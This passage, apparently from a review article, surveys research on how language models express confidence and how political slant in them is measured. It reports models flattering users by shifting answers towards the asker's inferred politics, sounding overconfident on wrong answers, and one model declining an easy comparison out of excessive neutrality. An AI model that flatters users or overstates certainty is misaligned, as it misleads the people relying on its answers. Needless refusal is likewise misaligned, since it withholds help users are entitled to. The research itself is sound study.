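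*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of each reasoning step with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. An AI judge rated how decisive the wording sounded, from 0 to 1. Alibaba's QwQ-32B solved 87 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, with an average decisiveness of 0.75. On a set of very hard expert questions it got 11 percent right, but its decisiveness fell only to 0.55. These figures don't measure overconfidence directly, because a step can be justifiably decisive even if the final answer is wrong.

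The estimates of internal confidence also stayed high on the expert questions, at 0.61 to 0.82, so answers worded to match any of them would still have sounded much too certain. The three estimates often differed for the same text. Prompts that had improved the wording of other models mostly failed with reasoning models.

Showing readers a model's reasoning has mixed effects. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each person saw one of five kinds of explanation and judged whether each answer was correct.

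| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. For full reasoning, the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that showing the reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Showing arguments for and against the answer looks most useful for catching mistakes, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

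People's opinion of the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, and their judgments were right 56 percent of the time. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36 percent, and their judgments were right 67 percent of the time.

A larger experiment found that visible reasoning can make people defer too much. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to make hiring decisions with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality fit, which they knew the model didn't have. Without visible reasoning, they agreed with the model 77.3 percent of the time in that half. Brief reasoning raised this to 81.3 percent and extensive reasoning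 to 81.7 percent. The rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without visible reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

Length made little difference here, unlike in the Steyvers study. This may be because the extensive version gave three lines of reasoning for the same recommendation, so readers had little reason to change a decision they had reached after reading one. The studies also measured different things, and a reader can become more confident in an answer without changing a yes-or-no decision.

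Readers could in principle take hesitation in a model's reasoning as a warning. In a small study, *ReTrace* (2025), some participants became more doubtful after seeing a model repeatedly check itself, but most of the others said that following the reasoning increased their trust.

### Assertive tone and missed errors

Tone can affect whether people notice a mistake. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early demonstration of this. They instructed several models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then paid raters to mark factual errors. They also checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

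Raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. Cautious responses had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings, and the cautious responses received the lowest ratings. Raters may have marked these responses down for being unhelpful rather than for being cautious, because the models were instructed to write them as if unfamiliar with the topic. When asked how to make sloe gin, for example, one model wrote that it knew little about it and described how to make ordinary gin.

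*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) isolated tone more cleanly by changing only words such as "perhaps" and "definitely". Each of 800 people read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short scenario. Some explanations contained a planted error, such as a contradiction or a missing step. People reported an error in 50.4 percent of hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of neutral ones and 40.5 percent of confident ones.

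These averages seem to include explanations without a planted error, since people reported errors in roughly 58 percent of the flawed ones. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. But the effect of tone was strongest for missing steps, so a drop in false alarms is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Tone barely changed how much people trusted the model (2.56 out of 7 for hedged explanations and 2.70 for the other two). A developer who measured only trust would have missed the effect on error detection.

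### Whether hedging helps, and what it costs

Hedging helps most when it appears on wrong answers, so its value depends on how well a model can detect its own errors. In one experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which of a model's messages were wrong added hedges to only those. People's acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59 to 34 percent, with no significant change for correct ones. When the hedges instead depended on the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged messages were correct, and the hedging produced no significant improvement.

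*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, and less on hedged answers, so leaving out words such as "definitely" isn't enough to prevent overreliance. Bilingual participants were also more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English, so a phrase that works as a warning in one language may fail in another. Readers can misunderstand numbers too. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that some people took "85% confident" to mean that the system had already verified the answer.

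*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research showing that training can improve the match between a model's hedges and its confidence. But ordinary post-training may weaken that match. It often uses a reward model, which scores responses and usually learns from human preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. A model trained on such scores could learn to sound certain even when uncertainty is warranted.

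Hedging seems to harm users' approval less. Park and colleagues found that it caused almost no loss of trust, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust and satisfaction. In *When Should I Trust This?*, signs of high confidence got slightly better ratings, but only while people didn't know whether the answer was right. Once they found out, a confident wrong answer damaged trust more than a correct answer marked as doubtful. A company that collects ratings as soon as people read an answer will therefore miss much of the damage from false confidence.

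## Political slant in questionnaires, tasks and readers' judgements

Political slant is a tendency to favour one side in disputes over values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. People who agree on the facts still disagree about values, so researchers can't check a model's answers to these questions against the facts, as they can with answers about medicine. They measure slant by giving the model a political questionnaire, by setting it a task such as labelling news articles, or by asking readers which way its answers lean. These methods can place the same model in very different political positions.

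### What 10,007 Americans saw

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models on 30 disputed topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 assessments of the answers. That is about 18 per person, or about 250 for each model on each topic.

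Participants compared answers head to head without knowing which models had written them. They said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and a model's score is the average of these judgements, Hall explains in *AI's Political Architecture*. For example, if a left slant counts as −1, no slant as 0 and a right slant as 1, a model scores −0.4 when 50 of 100 readers see a left slant, 40 see none and 10 see a right slant. Unlike Arena's votes, this method has a fixed neutral point, so every model can be found to lean the same way. A score of zero can mean either that readers saw no slant or that they disagreed about its direction.

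*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest. The overall averages for Google and DeepSeek were too close to neutral to count as slanted.

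The Democrats' judgements are the most informative. If an answer were exactly in the middle, Republicans might see it as slightly left-wing and Democrats as slightly right-wing. Since both groups usually saw a left slant, the readers' own politics can't fully explain the result.

Instructing the models to be neutral reduced perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. Readers also trusted the neutral answers more and were more willing to consider using the models. On the death penalty, for example, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides, whereas one from Alibaba had argued only for abolition. But the neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and readers may have responded partly to this cautious tone. Adding the same words to one-sided answers would show how much the tone matters.

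Hall's team repeated the study with models available by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave answers rated as unslanted much higher ratings for quality. This doesn't necessarily show that people prefer balance, because someone who likes an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted. Republicans and Democrats also each rated answers that leaned toward their own side higher than the other party did.

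### Questionnaires and news labels for the same models

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires and a news-labelling task. Each model completed each questionnaire ten times, and the researchers entered its answers on the questionnaires' websites to get the official scores.

The best-known of the three, the Political Compass, has 62 statements. It gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). All 26 models scored as economically left, and 25 also scored as libertarian. The scores were stable, with differences between models accounting for about 90 percent of the variation.

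Scores agreed less well between questionnaires. Economic scores on the Political Compass and SapplyValues, another of the three, correlated at 0.55. Social scores on the Political Compass were almost uncorrelated with SapplyValues' authority scores (0.05), but correlated at −0.64 with its cultural progressiveness scores. So a model that seems libertarian on the Political Compass may just have progressive cultural views.

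In the labelling task, the models read the headlines and first paragraphs of about 1,000 news articles and rated each from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right). Sakhawat and colleagues compared these ratings with labels from Ground News, a website that averages the ratings of three media-monitoring organisations. On average, the models rated articles 0.26 points further left than Ground News did, and 24 of the 26 models differed in that direction.

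This shift doesn't show that the models are left-wing. Ground News rates whole outlets, so a plain weather report in a right-wing newspaper gets a right-wing label, and a model that correctly calls the report neutral is counted as moving it left. Because the right-wing articles in the sample were further from the centre than the left-wing ones, a model that called every article neutral would have an average shift of about −0.09, a third of the observed figure. It's also unclear what the shift would mean in a person, since someone on the right might be more likely than others to see a neutral article as left-wing.

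The paper also reports that models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.1 percent of far-right content. The far-left figure comes from just three articles, each rated by 26 models (78 ratings in total), so it's weak evidence of a difference.

Models' questionnaire scores barely correlated with their slant in the labelling task. Sakhawat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.065 between a model's economic views and its errors on economic news. Across all the news articles, their averages for each model give a correlation of about 0.02 between the Political Compass economic score and the shift in labels. Grok 4 had the least left-wing economic score of the 26 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most left-wing, yet Grok shifted the labels further left (by 0.38 points, against 0.21 for Gemini). With only 26 models, the true correlation could still be as strong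 as 0.4 in either direction.

Labelling an article also differs from expressing a view, so even perfect measures of the two might not agree. Writing tasks are closer to ordinary use. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, then compared the results with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed on migration, crime and gender. The political middle may be different in the United States, so a model that is centrist by this measure could still seem left-wing to American readers.

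### The effect of who is asking

A model's questionnaire score also depends on who it is told is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

| What the prompt said about the asker | Answers closer to Democrats', range across models |
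|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that ordinary questionnaire results partly reflect sycophancy towards an asker whom the model takes to be left-leaning. However, the preference a model attributes to the asker may not have caused its answer. The much larger shift to the right may also be partly due to the starting scores of 70 to 77 percent, which leave more room to fall than to rise.

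*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found differences between models in 7,500 more natural conversations, in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT moved towards every user's position, Google's Gemma refused to take a position, and Grok moved only towards conservatives. A model's average position can therefore be a poor predictor of what a particular user will read. Readers' judgements have the same limitation if the prompts reveal nothing about the user, as in the Westwood study.

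### A method without human readers

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) tried to measure slant without relying on subjective human judgements. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues, which eight experts and colleagues reviewed. Models responded in free text, and another model, Mistral Small, sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

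The analysis uses item response theory, the family of formulas that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted for tendencies, and has two stages. The first applies the usual test-question formula, σ(a(θ − b)), to avoidance. Here θ, which usually stands for ability, is the model's tendency to avoid taking positions, and *b* is how strong that tendency must be before the model is likely to avoid a particular statement.

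The second stage covers only the responses that took a position, and θ now represents the model's place on a scale from left to right. For two neighbouring levels of agreement with statement *i*, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the formula is

P(the more right-wing of the two) = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢⱼ))

The value of bᵢⱼ can differ for each step *j*, so moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" can mean more on one statement than on another. An ordinary questionnaire that adds up points treats those steps as equal. The formula also gives more weight to statements that best separate left from right.

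To calibrate the scale, Wachter and colleagues trained left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. The original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55 percent of the time, and the original Llama 55.02 percent. The four trained versions avoided it 0.4 to 12.6 percent of the time. When the original models took a position, they scored between their left-wing and right-wing versions. The researchers conclude that earlier studies exaggerated slant by forcing models to choose.

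Measuring avoidance separately from slant is useful because a forced answer reveals little about a model that would normally decline to choose. But a score between those of two deliberately partisan models isn't necessarily neutral, and GPT-3.5's score is based on only the 7 percent of responses in which it took a position. The method would also count a response as avoidance if it declined to take sides but gave mostly one side's arguments, which readers could notice.

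The method still relies on human judgement, although Wachter and colleagues call it independent of subjective human evaluations. People chose the statements and the partisan training texts, and the AI model that sorted the responses may have its own biases. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study and plan to have people judge the responses in later research.

### When an accurate answer looks slanted

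The case for readers' judgements is that they record what users experience. A company that wants people with different politics to trust its chatbot needs to know whether they find its answers fair. A questionnaire given to the chatbot can't show that, because users rarely ask a chatbot to mark 62 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

The main objection is that readers may see slant in an accurate statement. Some may call a model's answer left-wing, for example, because it states that human activity is warming the climate. A company that trained its model only to reduce perceived slant might make the answer vaguer and less accurate. Hall acknowledges this problem, telling Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that some facts and principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. As an example of excessive neutrality, Hall's article cites Google's Gemini, which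 declined in 2024 to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more.

This objection does little to weaken the 2025 results, because the study mostly used questions about values. But those results can't show how readers would judge accurate answers to factual questions, which Hall's team plans to test.

A questionnaire avoids this problem because its score doesn't depend on readers' reactions. But someone still has to decide which answers count as left-wing, and, as with other forms of self-report, a model's answers may not match its ordinary behaviour. Timoneda cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

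Researchers could address the objection by having experts check answers for factual errors and omissions, and having readers from each party rate the same answers for slant. An accurate, complete answer that one party calls slanted would then need different treatment from one that leaves out a major argument.

### How companies test for even-handedness

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests that measure performance on tasks and use an AI judge instead of human readers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) rejects multiple-choice questionnaires as too narrow. Its test uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 checks the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side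 more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

OpenAI found about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The total includes answers to questions about recipes and programming, so the estimate doesn't measure how often political answers are biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposite sides, such as an essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the tested model helped both sides equally well, whether it refused, and whether it mentioned opposing arguments. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 percent of the pairs they both judged, compared with 85 percent agreement between people in a similar test.

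Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges, though Anthropic did check its results with a competitor's model. Readers might still disagree with both judges, since Hall reports that AI models' ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings.

Four models took part in both Anthropic's test and the Sakhawat study.

| Model | Political Compass economic score | Average shift in news labels | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test |
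|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −0.21 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −0.33 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.2 | −0.20 | 66% |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −0.38 | 96% |

Gemini and Grok are at opposite ends of the economic scale but almost equally even-handed on Anthropic's test. Readers in the late-summer survey placed the two in the opposite order to the questionnaire, rating Gemini the closest to neutral and Grok the most left-wing, although they may have seen different versions of the models. One explanation is that Gemini had to choose a side on the questionnaire, while its ordinary answers often gave both. Grok's economic score also excludes its cultural views, which were the second most progressive of the 26 models on SapplyValues. A model can do well on Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for both parties on request, and still favour one party when a user asks an open question.

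In a *Washington Post* test in June 2026, chatbots answered open questions and a reporter judged whether each answer gave left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* report the results.

| Model | Only left-wing arguments | Only right-wing arguments | Both |
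|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, which left little room for a second side, so these figures probably overstate how one-sided their normal answers are. Average slant scores can also hide one-sided answers. Subtracting the share of right-wing answers from the share of left-wing ones gives both Grok and Gemini a lead of 7 percentage points for the left. But Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok usually gave only one, which varied by question.
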